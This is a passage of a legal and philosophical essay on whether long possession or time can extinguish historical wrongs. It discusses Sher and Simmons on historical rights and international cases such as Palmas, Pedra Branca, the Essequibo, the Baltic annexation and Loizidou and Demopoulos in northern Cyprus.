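His example is a person whom a law school unfairly rejects. If admitted, this person might have become a wealthy lawyer, but only by studying and working for years. Since they did not do that work, it would be odd to award them everything they would have earned as a lawyer. They also had those years free for something else.

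If New York had left the Oneidas alone, some might have farmed well and others badly, and their children would have made further choices. After two centuries, almost nothing the present Oneidas would have had would come automatically from the reservation itself, because so much would have depended on those choices. Sher concludes that claims to compensation fade even without a rule that time cancels wrongs.

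His argument bears most directly on the claim for damages over 250,000 acres. Much of the land's present value comes from roads and businesses that other people built. Even if the Nonintercourse Act had been followed, the federal government might well have approved the sales, since the Act only required federal supervision and for much of the period the government wanted the Oneidas gone. The Oneidas might then have received a better price but still lost most of the land.

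The argument has little bearing on the test case, because a court deciding who should have received the rent in 1968 and 1969 need only know who had the right to possession in those years. It also doesn't apply to what the Oneidas wanted in Sherrill or to most of what the Cowichan won. Both nations said they still held a right they had never validly given up, and neither was asking for the wealth it would otherwise have had.

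The claimant in each case is also the nation that lost the land, so nobody has to trace an inheritance through eight generations. Someone must still guess what the nation would have done with the land, but for the Cowichan this is less speculative than usual. Colonial officials had begun to set aside a reserve for them at the village but never finished. If they had, the Cowichan could not have sold it freely to settlers and would quite possibly still have it.

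### Simmons on rights that shrink but survive

A. John Simmons replied in *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995) that Waldron and Sher both give up on historical rights too easily. He works in the tradition of John Locke, who held that people gain property by labouring on things and making them part of their lives, provided they leave a fair share for others. Simmons accepts that a fair share can shrink as the population grows. But he argues that people who must give up part of what they hold still have a right to keep the rest, not just to receive something of equal value.

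On this view, P must let Q drink from its waterhole during the drought but keeps a claim to a fair share of that water. Q could not satisfy that claim by giving P a barrel of water from somewhere else. Likewise, people whose land was stolen keep a right to that particular land, not just a vague claim on society's general wealth. They can ask for some of it back, adjusted to what others now need.

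Simmons also answers Sher by distinguishing between returning what is left of someone's property and compensating them for the life they might have led. For example, someone who gets a stolen bicycle back does not have to prove where they would have ridden it.

The Cowichan judgment looks a lot like a legal version of this idea. The old title survives on the same land, but the private lots there may change what the Cowichan can do with it. The objection is that nobody knows how much survives, and a family trying to renew its mortgage needs a definite answer. Simmons gives no formula for the size of a reduced share, and Young left the overlap to negotiation.

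The Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations also say the land is in their territory. Under Canadian law, title depends on who could exclude others from the land in 1846, but the ability to exclude people does not show a moral right to do so. If historical rights persist, a people whom the 1846 occupiers had kept off the land might still have rights to it.

Simmons's argument supports the Oneidas' claim to own the land more clearly than their claim to be exempt from tax on it. They wanted a small part of the particular land they had lost and got it without displacing anyone, which is a very modest restoration. But owning land does not include a right to govern it, and Locke's account of property does not settle who may tax it. For the tax claim, the Oneidas also needed the treaty and Stevens's point that only Congress could override it.

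### Does supersession reward people for holding out?

If a wrongful holding can become just, a thief seems to have good reason to stall. Critics worry that a state could take land, fill it with settlers and schools, fight every lawsuit, and then cite the settlers and schools as the changed circumstances that make its holding just.

Waldron replies that a change in circumstances, not time alone, makes a holding rightful, and that the change would have had the same effect if nobody had done anything wrong. P would have had to share its water in the drought whether or not Q had entered without permission earlier. Q therefore gains nothing from its wrong that it would not have gained by waiting, so there is no incentive to seize things early.

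This answer works well for the savanna, where Q did not cause the drought, but less well when the wrongdoer causes the change. If Q had poisoned the other water holes, few people would think that its need cancelled the original wrong, although it would be cruel to let Q's children go thirsty. New York's case lies between these two. The population of North America would have grown without the illegal purchases, so the Oneidas might have had to share some land eventually. But the farms and towns on the reservation exist largely because the state bought that land and opened it to settlement.

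Waldron's reply also covers only the land that a fair division would have required the original owners to give up. The Oneidas went from 300,000 acres to 32. No plausible duty to share land would have required so large a loss, so the argument does not cover most of what New York took. Even where supersession succeeds, the taker still owes compensation for the years before circumstances changed. In the waterhole example, Q should pay for the water it drank from the other group's hole while its own was still full.

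Charging for those years would remove much of the incentive to hold out, and it would leave present residents where they are. The dismissal of the Oneidas' damages claim is therefore harder to defend than *Sherrill* itself. A government that knew this rule in advance would have a reason to ignore the law, avoid paying, and let the expectations build up.

British Columbia faces the opposite incentive, because if Young's ruling stands, the Crown cannot defeat a constitutional claim by waiting. The cost could fall on a farmer or homeowner who bought from someone who had bought from the Crown. Those owners relied on a title that the government had issued and registered, and the government collected the money when it first sold the land. If the Cowichan's title and the private titles prove incompatible, the fairest course would be for the Crown to pay, either by buying out willing owners or by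 compensating the Cowichan for land that stays in private hands.

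## Pedra Branca and the Essequibo, where states rely on long peaceful control

Justice Ginsburg took the idea of acquiescence, which she applied against the Oneidas, mainly from disputes over territory. Governments can also lose land by staying silent, but international law has no limitation statute, land register or agreed number of years. In 2008 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that the small island of Pedra Branca had passed from Malaysia's side to Singapore's without a treaty. The same court is now deciding whether Guyana keeps the Essequibo, which makes up more than two-thirds of the country.

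The title that states claim in these disputes is sovereignty, the right to govern a place and keep other states from governing it. Sovereignty doesn't depend on owning the land, so a state can sell every field in a province and still be sovereign there.

### Eighty-eight taxpayers on Palmas

On 21 January 1906 General Leonard Wood, an American governor in the southern Philippines, visited Palmas (also called Miangas), a small island about halfway between Mindanao and the nearest islands of what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, under a treaty whose boundary lines enclosed Palmas. Wood found that the Dutch considered the island theirs. After nineteen years of correspondence, the two governments agreed to let one member of the Permanent Court of Arbitration decide. The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, ruled for the Netherlands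 in the *Island of Palmas case* (1928).

The Americans relied on Spain's discovery of the island and on its closeness to the rest of the Philippines. Huber gave no weight to closeness. He thought discovery could give at most an "inchoate" title, an incomplete claim that a state has to complete by occupying the territory. The Dutch said they had governed Palmas for more than two centuries through treaties with local princes. Huber held that a continuous and peaceful display of sovereignty "is as good as a title". By "peaceful" he meant peaceful in relation to other states.

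His reason was that sovereignty carries duties. A state must protect the rights of other states and their citizens within its territory, which it cannot do if it is never there. He added that national legal systems can protect ownership that the owner does not exercise, because they have courts to enforce it, but that even they limit this protection through prescription. International law has no authority above the states, so he thought it could not treat sovereignty as a right that exists without anyone exercising it.

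The Dutch evidence was thin. The colonial official who visited in November 1895 believed he was the first to do so. But the Netherlands could show that the islanders had paid tribute to a ruler under Dutch authority, that a tax table listed 88 of them at one florin each, and that a Dutch warship had called twice in 1898. Huber thought this was enough for a small and distant island. He set no minimum number of years, requiring only that Dutch authority existed in 1898 and had lasted long enough before then for a rival to have had a "reasonable possibility" of finding out about it. Nobody had protested against Dutch rule in those islands between 1666 and 1906.

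Huber called this way of gaining sovereignty "so-called prescription", but he did not find that Spain had ever been sovereign over Palmas. The Dutch won by governing better than a rival with a weak claim, much as the chimney sweeper's boy beat the goldsmith. Huber said they would have won even with an incomplete title, because an incomplete claim based on governing beats one based on discovery. The award is therefore weak support for the harder proposition that long control can defeat a state that already has title.

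It also had little to do with whether Dutch rule was legitimate. The islanders gave evidence about whom they had paid, but nobody asked them which government they wanted.

### Farming an island in the Chobe

Namibia tried the harder proposition seventy years later. In the International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), it disputed with Botswana an island of 3.5 square kilometres in the Chobe River that is under water for several months of the year. An Anglo-German treaty of 1890 had put the border in the river's main channel. The ICJ found that this was the northern channel, which left the island in Botswana. Namibia's fallback argument was that it had gained the island by acquisitive prescription, whatever the treaty meant. It proposed four conditions:

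- The state must possess the territory as a sovereign (lawyers use the French phrase *à titre de souverain*).
- The possession must be peaceful and uninterrupted.
- It must be public.
- It must last for a certain length of time.

Botswana accepted the doctrine and the conditions, but denied that Namibia met them. The Court agreed with Botswana about the facts and said it therefore did not need to decide the doctrine's status in international law.

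Namibia relied mainly on the Masubia, a people from its side of the river who had farmed the island since before colonial rule. It argued that German and South African officials had governed them through their chiefs, so their presence counted as government, and that Botswana and its predecessor had made no formal claim until 1984. The Court found only that the Masubia had farmed the island seasonally. It noted that people in African border regions often cross to plant or graze without either government minding. When South Africa, which then ruled Namibia, claimed the island in the late 1940s, the British authorities in what became Botswana hesitated and then rejected the claim, which ruled out acquiescence. The Court decided in Botswana's favour by eleven votes to four.

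The Grahams gained title to 57 acres of Berkshire by grazing and ploughing, but such acts support a state's claim only if they are done on its authority. A protest also has more effect between states than in England, where a letter demanding land back does not stop time from running. This seems fair, because an English owner can sue, but the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. A protest may therefore be all a government can do.

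The Masubia had used the island for longer than either state had existed. The Court's order protected boats from both countries but did not deal with farming. British officials had treated the Masubia's use of the island as a separate matter that deserved protection whoever was sovereign, which is probably the best view.

### A lighthouse on Johor's rock

Pedra Branca, which Malaysia calls Pulau Batu Puteh, is a granite island 137 metres long at the eastern entrance to the Singapore Strait. It is 7.7 nautical miles from the Malaysian state of Johor and about 24 from Singapore. The British built the Horsburgh lighthouse on it in 1850 and 1851, and Singapore still runs it.

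Singapore argued that Pedra Branca had belonged to no state when the British arrived. The International Court of Justice rejected this in *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008) and found that the Sultan of Johor was sovereign there in 1844. Singapore therefore had to show that an existing title had later passed to it, which the Dutch never had to do for Palmas.

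Malaysia said the British had only had permission to run a lighthouse. In November 1844 the Sultan and his senior official, the Temenggong, had replied to the British governor, whose letters are now lost. The Temenggong wrote that the East India Company was at "full liberty" to build a lighthouse near Point Romania, on the coast of Johor, or at any other suitable spot. If this was a licence, on the logic of English property law the British could have stayed for centuries without gaining title. The governor, however, told his superiors that Johor had agreed to give up the site. The Court thought the letters "could not be more inconclusive" and turned to what the two sides had done since.

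Johor had been more careful with another island, Pulau Pisang. When it let the British put a lighthouse there, it signed a formal deed in 1900 that allowed it to take the land back if they neglected the light.

### The letter of 1953

In 1953 Singapore was working out the extent of its territorial waters, and on 12 June its colonial secretary asked Johor whether any document showed a lease, grant or cession of Pedra Branca. On 21 September Johor's acting state secretary replied that "the Johore Government does not claim ownership of Pedra Branca". Singapore's officials agreed among themselves that they could now claim the island, but they made no public announcement.

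Malaysia objected that ownership is different from sovereignty. The Court accepted the distinction but pointed out that the enquiry was about territorial waters, which depend on sovereignty, so the answer must have been about sovereignty too.

Malaysia also argued that the official had no authority to renounce territory, because agreements made in 1948 gave Britain control of Johor's external affairs. The Court replied that Britain did not count as a foreign state under the agreement with Johor, and that an official needs no special power to answer a request for information. This may be legally right, but it is uncomfortable because Johor was hardly free to act independently. The question came from a British colony and reached Johor through the Sultan's British adviser, while Britain ran Johor's diplomacy.

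The Court treated the letter only as evidence that by 1953 Johor did not think it was sovereign over the island. It did not treat the letter as a binding promise, since Johor was only answering a question. Singapore could not use estoppel, which stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has acted on, because it admitted that it had not changed its conduct after receiving the letter.

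### What Singapore did, and what Malaysia didn't

The Court looked for acts that only a sovereign would perform. Most of what Britain and Singapore had done before 1953 was ordinary lighthouse work, which did not count as evidence of sovereignty.

| Singapore's conduct | Malaysia's answer | Weight in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated shipwrecks nearby, including a Panamanian vessel in 1979 | Lighthouse operators have such duties | Significant |
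| Controlled visits by Malaysian surveyors in 1974 and 1978 | A keeper controls access to any lighthouse | Significant |
| Flew its ensign (maritime flag) over the lighthouse | An ensign shows nationality, not sovereignty | Some |
| Installed military radio equipment in 1977 | Singapore did this secretly | The act of a sovereign, whether or not Malaysia knew |
| Advertised for bids to enlarge the island in 1978 | Singapore never went ahead | Supported Singapore |
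| Sent naval patrols | Malaysia's navy patrolled there too | None |

Malaysia did not protest against the shipwreck investigations until June 2003. In 1968 it had asked Singapore to take down its flag on Pulau Pisang, but not the one on Pedra Branca. Malaysia's case was also hurt by six of its own official maps, published between 1962 and 1975, that labelled the island "Singapore". The lawyer Coalter Lathrop (2008) points to these maps in a case note with the same title as the judgment.

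Malaysia did object at times. In 1978 one of its officials told a Singaporean diplomat that the Malaysian government was "somewhat upset" about the flag and about Singapore turning away survey boats, and that it would write to claim sovereignty. In 1979 Malaysia published a map that put the island in its waters. Singapore protested on 14 February 1980, and the Court dated the dispute from that protest. Courts usually give little weight to what states do after a dispute begins, because a government could stage acts of sovereignty to improve its case.

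The Court held by twelve votes to four that Pedra Branca belongs to Singapore. It found that sovereignty had passed by 1980 but did not say when. Malaysia kept Middle Rocks, 0.6 nautical miles away, by fifteen votes to one, because Singapore's conduct on Pedra Branca did not extend to them. The Court also held by fifteen votes to one that South Ledge, which is visible only at low tide, belongs to whichever state has the waters around it. Malaysia asked the Court to revise the judgment in 2017, citing newly found British documents, but withdrew the request the next year.

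### Why the Court spoke of a shared understanding

The Court said sovereignty could pass without a treaty in two ways. States can agree tacitly, through their conduct, or the sovereign can acquiesce by failing to respond when another state openly acts as sovereign. In the Court's words, "silence may also speak", but only when the other state's conduct calls for a response. Either way, the evidence must leave no doubt, because stable borders matter so much to states.

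The court never said which of these had happened. It described a "convergent evolution of the positions of the Parties regarding title" and did not mention prescription in its conclusion. This was partly because Singapore had said that prescription had "no role to play", since on its main theory there was no earlier sovereign to displace. Its argument that it had governed the island while Malaysia did nothing was only a fallback. The court could therefore avoid a disputed doctrine, as it had in the Chobe case. Presumably the judges also found it easier to say that Johor had come to agree than that it had lost territory through the passage of time.

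Lathrop reads the Court's wording as describing a tacit agreement and thinks the judgment made such an agreement easier to prove. He also finds it hard to see how gaining title by acquiescence differs from ordinary prescription. The *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* argues that Britain and Singapore had never shown clearly and publicly that they meant to be sovereign, so Malaysia's silence could not count as consent.

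The dissenters have a good point about the radio equipment, which Malaysia may not have known about, and about an enlargement that never happened. The letter and the maps are harder to dismiss because they came from Johor and Malaysia. Even so, "convergent evolution" resembles the lost grants that English judges presumed behind old rights of way, because in both cases judges attribute the effect of long use to an agreement that nobody can find.

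### Fifty years in the treaty of 1897

The Essequibo dispute went to arbitration under an explicit rule of prescription. Britain acquired the Dutch colonies in what is now Guyana in 1814, and Venezuela claimed everything west of the Essequibo River as Spain's successor. In 1897, under American pressure, Britain agreed to arbitration. Under Article IV of the Treaty of Washington, "adverse holding or prescription during a period of fifty years" was to "make a good title", and the arbitrators could treat "exclusive political control of a district, as well as actual settlement thereof" as sufficient.

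This rule is about as close as states have come to writing a limitation act for territory. It set a fixed number of years and did not require good faith or any sign that the losing side had consented. Political control was enough, so Britain did not need settlers throughout the territory it claimed. A separate rule let the arbitrators give newer settlements whatever weight justice and international law required.

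The tribunal had two British judges, two American judges on Venezuela's side, and the Russian jurist Friedrich Martens. No Venezuelan sat on it. On 3 October 1899 it unanimously gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco and gave Britain most of the rest. The arbitrators published no reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the boundary they based on fifty years of possession, on older Dutch titles or on compromise.

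In *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*, Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that a joint British and Venezuelan commission then marked the border on the ground, and that the parties signed an agreement accepting it in 1905. The ministry says Venezuela respected and relied on the award for more than six decades, until declaring it void in 1962.

Venezuela's main evidence was a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its lawyers in 1899, published in 1949 after his death. He wrote that Martens had pressed the American arbitrators to join a unanimous award by threatening to vote for a line even better for Britain, and he suspected a deal between Britain and Russia. The memorandum is weak evidence because Mallet-Prevost had represented the disappointed side and was recalling, more than forty years later, a conversation he had only heard about. He may also have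 been describing nothing more than hard bargaining among the arbitrators. But the tribunal gave no reasons for its award, which invites this kind of suspicion.

### Did Venezuela accept the border?

Guyana mainly argues that the award is valid and settles the border. If so, the Court does not need to decide whether fifty years of possession had given Britain title, because that question was for the arbitrators.

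Guyana also argues that Venezuela accepted the award and cannot now reject it. Guyana has a good precedent in a 1960 case, where the ICJ held that Nicaragua could no longer challenge the King of Spain's 1906 border award because it had recognised the award as valid and then raised no objection for years.

Acceptance and the fifty-year rule are separate grounds for title. Under the rule, Britain could gain land by controlling it before the arbitration, even if Venezuela objected throughout. Acceptance depends on what Venezuela did after 1899. The two grounds are also hard to combine, because if Venezuela agreed to the border, British control of the land on the other side was no longer adverse. Unlike a squatter, whose claim fails if the owner gives permission, a state secures its title when its neighbour consents to the border.

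If the award were void, Guyana might not be able to rely on the fifty-year rule. Britain held the territory for another sixty-three years between the award and Venezuela's repudiation of it, but the treaty set the rule only for that arbitration. Guyana would have to show that the rule still applies or that general international law has a similar one.

Venezuela's best reply to the argument that it accepted the award is that a state cannot accept a fraud it does not know about. On this view, its silence before 1949 should not count, and it waited only thirteen years after that. The reply has some force for the alleged deal, which was secret, but none for the award's lack of reasons, which was obvious on the day of the award. Venezuela still signed the 1905 agreement. Guyana has the stronger case unless there is much better evidence of fraud than the memorandum.

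In 2020, the ICJ accepted jurisdiction over the validity of the award. Hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and in September Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that a ruling was likely early in 2027. The Court had set no date for the ruling by 21 November, according to Silva's *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026), and no judgment had appeared by early December.

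Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, has said that the country will not accept the Court's role. She restated Venezuela's claim in an official statement, which De La Cruz (2026) reported for state radio in *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*. Guyana has refused direct talks and promised to abide by the ruling, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (2026).

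### Does prescription exist between states?

Legal writers disagree about whether states can gain territory by acquisitive prescription. *Oppenheim's International Law*, the classic British treatise, accepts that they can if they govern undisturbed for long enough to create a general conviction that the situation fits the international order. D. H. N. Johnson defended the doctrine in a 1950 article that listed the same four conditions Namibia later used. Huber cited an American judgment that relied on Emer de Vattel and Henry Wheaton, two older authorities who accepted prescription.

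Marcelo Kohen, a professor in Geneva who was one of Malaysia's counsel over Pedra Branca, rejects the doctrine of prescription in *Possession contestée et souveraineté territoriale* (1997). He argues that possession alone cannot displace a state that has title, and that what other writers call prescription is that state's consent, which can be tacit. Kopela (2010), in *Current legal developments*, discusses Pedra Branca in terms of both prescription and tacit agreement, and asks what part acquiescence plays in establishing each.

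Some advocates have argued both for and against claims based on long control. Elihu Lauterpacht was counsel for Namibia when it relied on prescription and for Malaysia when it resisted Singapore's claim to Pedra Branca. Ian Brownlie opposed Namibia's argument on behalf of Botswana and later helped Singapore argue its claim.

The ICJ's decisions fit Kohen's view better. The Court avoided the issue in the Chobe case and relied on a shared understanding in Pedra Branca. In 2002 it rejected Nigeria's claim to villages near Lake Chad that Nigeria had been governing, because Cameroon already had title by treaty and had not acquiesced in losing it. The 1897 treaty is evidence for either side. Britain and Venezuela evidently thought prescription between states made sense, but they may have written the rule down because general international law did not already contain it.

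Whether a claim is labelled prescription or acquiescence often makes no difference to the result. A timely protest blocks acquiescence, and it also means the possession is not peaceful, which prescription requires it to be. Some supporters of prescription argue, however, that a state which keeps protesting must eventually take the dispute to an international body if one is available. Under Kohen's approach, a state that keeps objecting should not lose its title just because it never sued.

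The difference between prescription and acquiescence is clearer when the old sovereign is silent for a reason other than consent. It may not have known what was happening, or it may have been unable to object, as can happen when territory is seized by force. Prescription could still give the possessor title because it depends mainly on the possessor's conduct, whereas acquiescence requires a silence that the possessor could fairly read as agreement. Requiring consent is morally better, since a state that took land wrongly would gain title only if the victim later gave up its claim. But it also makes borders less certain, because courts must work out what governments knew and meant a century ago.

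Without the 1953 letter and the maps, Singapore would have had trouble proving that Johor or Malaysia had agreed to anything, but it could still have argued that it had run the island for more than a century. Similarly, if Venezuela was deceived in 1899, its acceptance of the border would be in doubt, but Guyana might still have title by prescription.

About 125,000 people live in the Essequibo, including many Indigenous communities. They and their families have built their lives under British and then Guyanese rule, and most had no part in whatever happened among the arbitrators. That gives them a strong moral claim to a say in which country they belong to, even if the award is void.

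## The Baltic states and northern Cyprus, where control began by force

In England it makes no difference how a squatter first got onto the land, but a state that takes territory by force today gains no title to it, however long it stays. The Soviet Union ruled Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania for about half a century, and many governments never accepted that it had any right to them. In northern Cyprus, European judges applied the same rule to private houses and orchards. After thirty-five years, though, they decided that the owners could no longer insist on getting them back.

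### How conquest stopped giving title

Conquest was once a lawful way to gain territory under certain conditions. Kohen and Hébié (2021), in *Territory, Acquisition*, trace the change to an 1890 conference of American states. In 1928 most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. When Japan overran Manchuria, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, announced in January 1932 that his country would not recognise gains made in breach of that pact. The United Nations Charter of 1945 then banned the use of force against another state's territory. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must not recognise any territorial gain made by force, and the ICJ treats this as a rule that binds every state.

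The modern ban on conquest does not apply to older conquests because of a principle that Max Huber set out when he awarded Palmas to the Netherlands. Under this principle, a court must judge whether a state gained a right by the law in force at the time. The United States won California from Mexico in a war that ended with a treaty in 1848, when a victor could lawfully impose such terms, so the ban does not affect its title. Without this principle, almost every border would be open to challenge. The principle is less satisfying morally, since conquering states largely wrote the law that allowed their conquests.

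Huber added that a right must also keep meeting the conditions that later law imposes. Kohen and Hébié apply this to colonies, arguing that once international law recognised colonised peoples' right to decide their own future, the colonial power's sovereignty shrank to a right to administer the territory until they had decided. An old conquest that was lawful at the time can therefore lose its legal basis. But the United Nations has applied the right to decide only to peoples under colonial or foreign domination, so most old borders can't be challenged on this ground.

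### Half a century of Soviet rule

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. By the end of September they had assigned nearly all of the Baltic region to the Soviet side. Moscow pressed the three Baltic states to accept Soviet bases, and in June 1940 it gave each an ultimatum and sent in the Red Army. In July new governments held elections that allowed only approved candidates. The new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which admitted all three countries in early August.

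The Soviet annexation of the Baltic states was probably unlawful even by the standards of 1940. The Soviet Union had signed non-aggression treaties with all three states, as well as the Kellogg–Briand Pact. The Soviet government could say that the states had joined by consent, but its troops had arrived before the elections. The case against the annexation therefore does not depend on applying the UN Charter retroactively.

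On 23 July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the "devious processes" that were destroying the three Baltic republics. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation, though other governments were less consistent. Latvia and Lithuania kept their legations in Washington, and Estonia kept a consulate general in New York.

| State | Position on the annexation | What it did |
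|---|---|---|
| United States | Never recognised it | Froze Baltic assets in 1940 and kept dealing with pre-war diplomats |
| United Kingdom | Accepted Soviet control as a fact but not as lawful | Used Baltic gold to settle claims with Moscow in the late 1960s; agreed in 1992 to replace it |
| Sweden | Recognised it | Handed Baltic gold to the Soviet Union in 1940; repaid it after independence |
| Australia | Recognised it in 1974 | Withdrew recognition the next year, after a change of government |

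Soviet rule was public and long, but it did not meet the requirement of peaceful possession that governs claims like Singapore's to Pedra Branca, because it began with an invasion and other states kept objecting. That requirement can decide the outcome. Under the fifty-year rule in the 1897 treaty on the Essequibo, which did not require the loser's consent, the Soviet Union would have had good title to the Baltic states by the summer of 1990, if one ignores the German occupation from 1941 to 1944.

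### What non-recognition preserved

The Baltic states became free because of their own mass movements and the weakening of the Soviet government, not because of non-recognition. Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990, and Estonia and Latvia followed in August 1991. The Soviet government recognised their independence on 6 September, and the three states joined the United Nations eleven days later.

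Non-recognition supported the Baltic states' claim to be the same states that had existed before 1940. Many Western governments spoke of resuming diplomatic relations instead of recognising new countries. Ernst Jaakson, who had represented Estonia in New York for decades, became its ambassador. The three states recovered gold and embassy buildings, and refused to take on any of the Soviet Union's debt because they did not regard themselves as its successors.

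Continuity also shaped who became a citizen. Estonia and Latvia gave citizenship automatically to people who had been citizens in 1940 and to their descendants. Most people who had moved there under Soviet rule, and their children, had to apply, which left roughly three in ten residents of each country without its citizenship in the early 1990s. Lithuania, where far fewer people had moved under Soviet rule, offered citizenship to almost everyone.

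The legal argument for the Estonian and Latvian approach was strong, since an illegal annexation could not change who their citizens were. The moral argument was weaker, because someone born in Riga in 1965 to parents from Smolensk had taken no part in the annexation and might have no other home. Denying title to the state that took the territory does not settle what the territory's new government owes to people who grew up there.

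The refusal also did not restore the old borders. Near the end of the war Moscow had moved parts of eastern Estonia and Latvia into the Russian republic, and Russia kept them. Latvia accepted the loss in a border treaty in 2007. Estonia signed treaties on the same basis in 2005 and 2014, but neither came into force. A state may give up territory by agreement even if it first lost the land by force, provided nobody forces it to agree. Estonia and Latvia were free to refuse, as they had not been in 1940, but they had little prospect of getting the land back.

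### The advisory opinion of July 2024

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ about Israel's conduct in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip, which Israel had captured in 1967. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024) contains the Court's answer, including its fullest discussion of whether a long occupation can give the occupier sovereignty.

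A state occupies foreign territory when it has effective control of it. It must run the territory for the benefit of the people who live there and, in principle, leave their laws in place. It may use public land and forests but not deplete them. The Court held that these powers are based on the assumption that occupation is temporary, and that occupation cannot transfer title "regardless of the duration". The occupier gains no additional powers over time and remains bound by its duties.

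This reasoning partly resembles English law. Like a tenant, an occupier that governs only as an administrator holds the land under someone else's title, so its conduct cannot support a claim to sovereignty. But while a squatter starts the limitation period by treating the land as their own, an occupier that does the equivalent, by annexing the territory, commits a further breach. The Court found that Israel's settlements, roads and laws were designed to have irreversible effects. It held that Israel had used them to annex large parts of the territory, in violation of the ban on acquiring territory by force.

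The Court found the occupation unlawful because of the annexation and Israel's obstruction of the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It did not base that finding on how long the occupation had lasted, and said that the law of occupation sets no time limit. But it thought the length of the obstruction made the breach worse, whereas under ordinary rules of prescription each further year helps the possessor.

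Two participants in the proceedings argued that Israel had historical ties and valid claims to the land. The Court replied that it had not been asked to rule on historical claims and had received no information to support them, and that in any case a state may not use force to settle a dispute about sovereignty. A state therefore cannot gain title by seizing land, even if it sincerely believes the land was already its own. This is the main difference from *Pye*, where the Grahams' conduct could give them title even though they had no earlier claim to the fields.

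The judges found by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. Three of the four dissenters, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu, still agreed that Israel must evacuate its settlers and make reparation, and only Vice-President Sebutinde voted against those conclusions. The Court also said, by twelve votes to three, that other states must not recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the Court was describing duties it thought states already had.

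### Titina Loizidou's ten plots

Turkey invaded Cyprus on 20 July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Turkey said it was protecting the island's Turkish minority. Its forces took roughly the northern third of the island, most of the Greek Cypriots there fled south, and many Turkish Cypriots moved north. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriot authorities proclaimed the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises.

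Titina Loizidou had grown up in Kyrenia, on the northern coast, and owned ten plots of land there. Builders had started a block of flats on one plot, and she planned to live in one of the flats. After the invasion Turkish forces kept her out. In 1989 she joined a march of women demanding to go home, and the Turkish Cypriot police detained her for more than ten hours. She filed a complaint in Strasbourg that July.

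In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether Loizidou still owned her land in northern Cyprus. The court could consider only events after 22 January 1990, when Turkey accepted its jurisdiction. Turkey argued that she had lost the land before then, because the taking of property had begun in 1974 and had "ripened into an irreversible expropriation" in 1985, when the northern authorities adopted a constitution that declared abandoned property to be theirs. If Turkey was right, nothing had happened since 1990 for her to complain about, but if she still owned the land, Turkey was violating her rights every day it kept her out.

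The court held that Loizidou still owned her land. Other states did not regard northern Cyprus as a state, so the court did not accept that its constitution could end her title. The court accepted that international law gives effect to some acts of an unrecognised government, such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring them would only hurt the inhabitants, but it did not extend this to confiscating a refugee's land. In 1998 it ordered Turkey to pay Loizidou for the loss of use of her land, and Turkey paid in 2003.

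### Why Demopoulos stopped short of return

Other owners brought the same complaint, and in 2005 the court told Turkey to create a remedy for all of them. An earlier compensation commission could not return land, and most of its members lived in Greek Cypriots' houses or on their land. The northern authorities replaced it with an Immovable Property Commission, which could return land, exchange it for other land or pay compensation. The new commission had two foreign members, and people who occupied Greek Cypriot property could not serve on it.

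In *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey* (2010), eight groups of applicants argued that they should not have to use the commission. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected their argument and declared the applications inadmissible. It held that they had to go to the commission before applying to the Court, and that a remedy could be adequate even if it did not return their land.

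The applicants still had formal title, but the judges said that with time a title could be "emptied of any practical consequences". They did not say that Turkey or the occupants had become the owners. They cited *Pye* on the close link between ownership and possession, but said they would "eschew any notion" that military occupation worked like adverse possession.

This was partly a point about evidence. Since *Loizidou*, owners had been claiming lost rent for land they still owned, and could in theory have kept returning to the court until the Cyprus dispute ended. After thirty-five years, much of the property had changed hands. Some claimants had inherited land they had never seen, and estimates of their lost earnings from it were becoming guesswork.

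The judges were also concerned about the people now living there, who included Turkish Cypriots who had fled the south as well as settlers from Turkey. They refused to require a government to evict potentially large numbers of families, and said that redress for old injuries should not create disproportionate new wrongs. They added that property has a monetary value, so proper compensation is generally a fair result for the owner.

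| | *Loizidou* (1996) | *Demopoulos* (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the invasion | 22 years | 35 years |
| Who has title? | The displaced owner | The displaced owner |
| Effect of the northern authorities' acts | Their constitution could not end her title | Their commission could provide a remedy |
| What redress is enough? | Payment for loss of use while she remained the owner | Return, exchange or compensation |

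The result resembles Merrill's proposal for knowing trespassers, who would keep the land but pay for it. The former owners fare much better than the company in *Pye*, which lost its land without compensation. But Pye could have sued at any time during the twelve-year limitation period, whereas Greek Cypriots could not bring individual complaints against Turkey in Strasbourg until 1987. The applicants objected that the decision let Turkey benefit from its own illegality. The objection was reasonable, because Turkey had kept them out and the decades of exclusion then became a reason not to let them return.

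The concern for current occupants is persuasive when a family's only home is on the land, especially if the family lost its own home in the south, but it does not apply to an empty field or a military zone. A UN peace plan that Greek Cypriot voters rejected in 2004 made finer distinctions. In areas that would stay under Turkish Cypriot administration, it would have let many former owners recover a home they had built or had lived in for at least ten years. Current users could have kept a property by giving up one of similar value that they had lost on the other side. The court left such choices to the commission, which had returned property to only four of the first 85 applicants whose cases it concluded.

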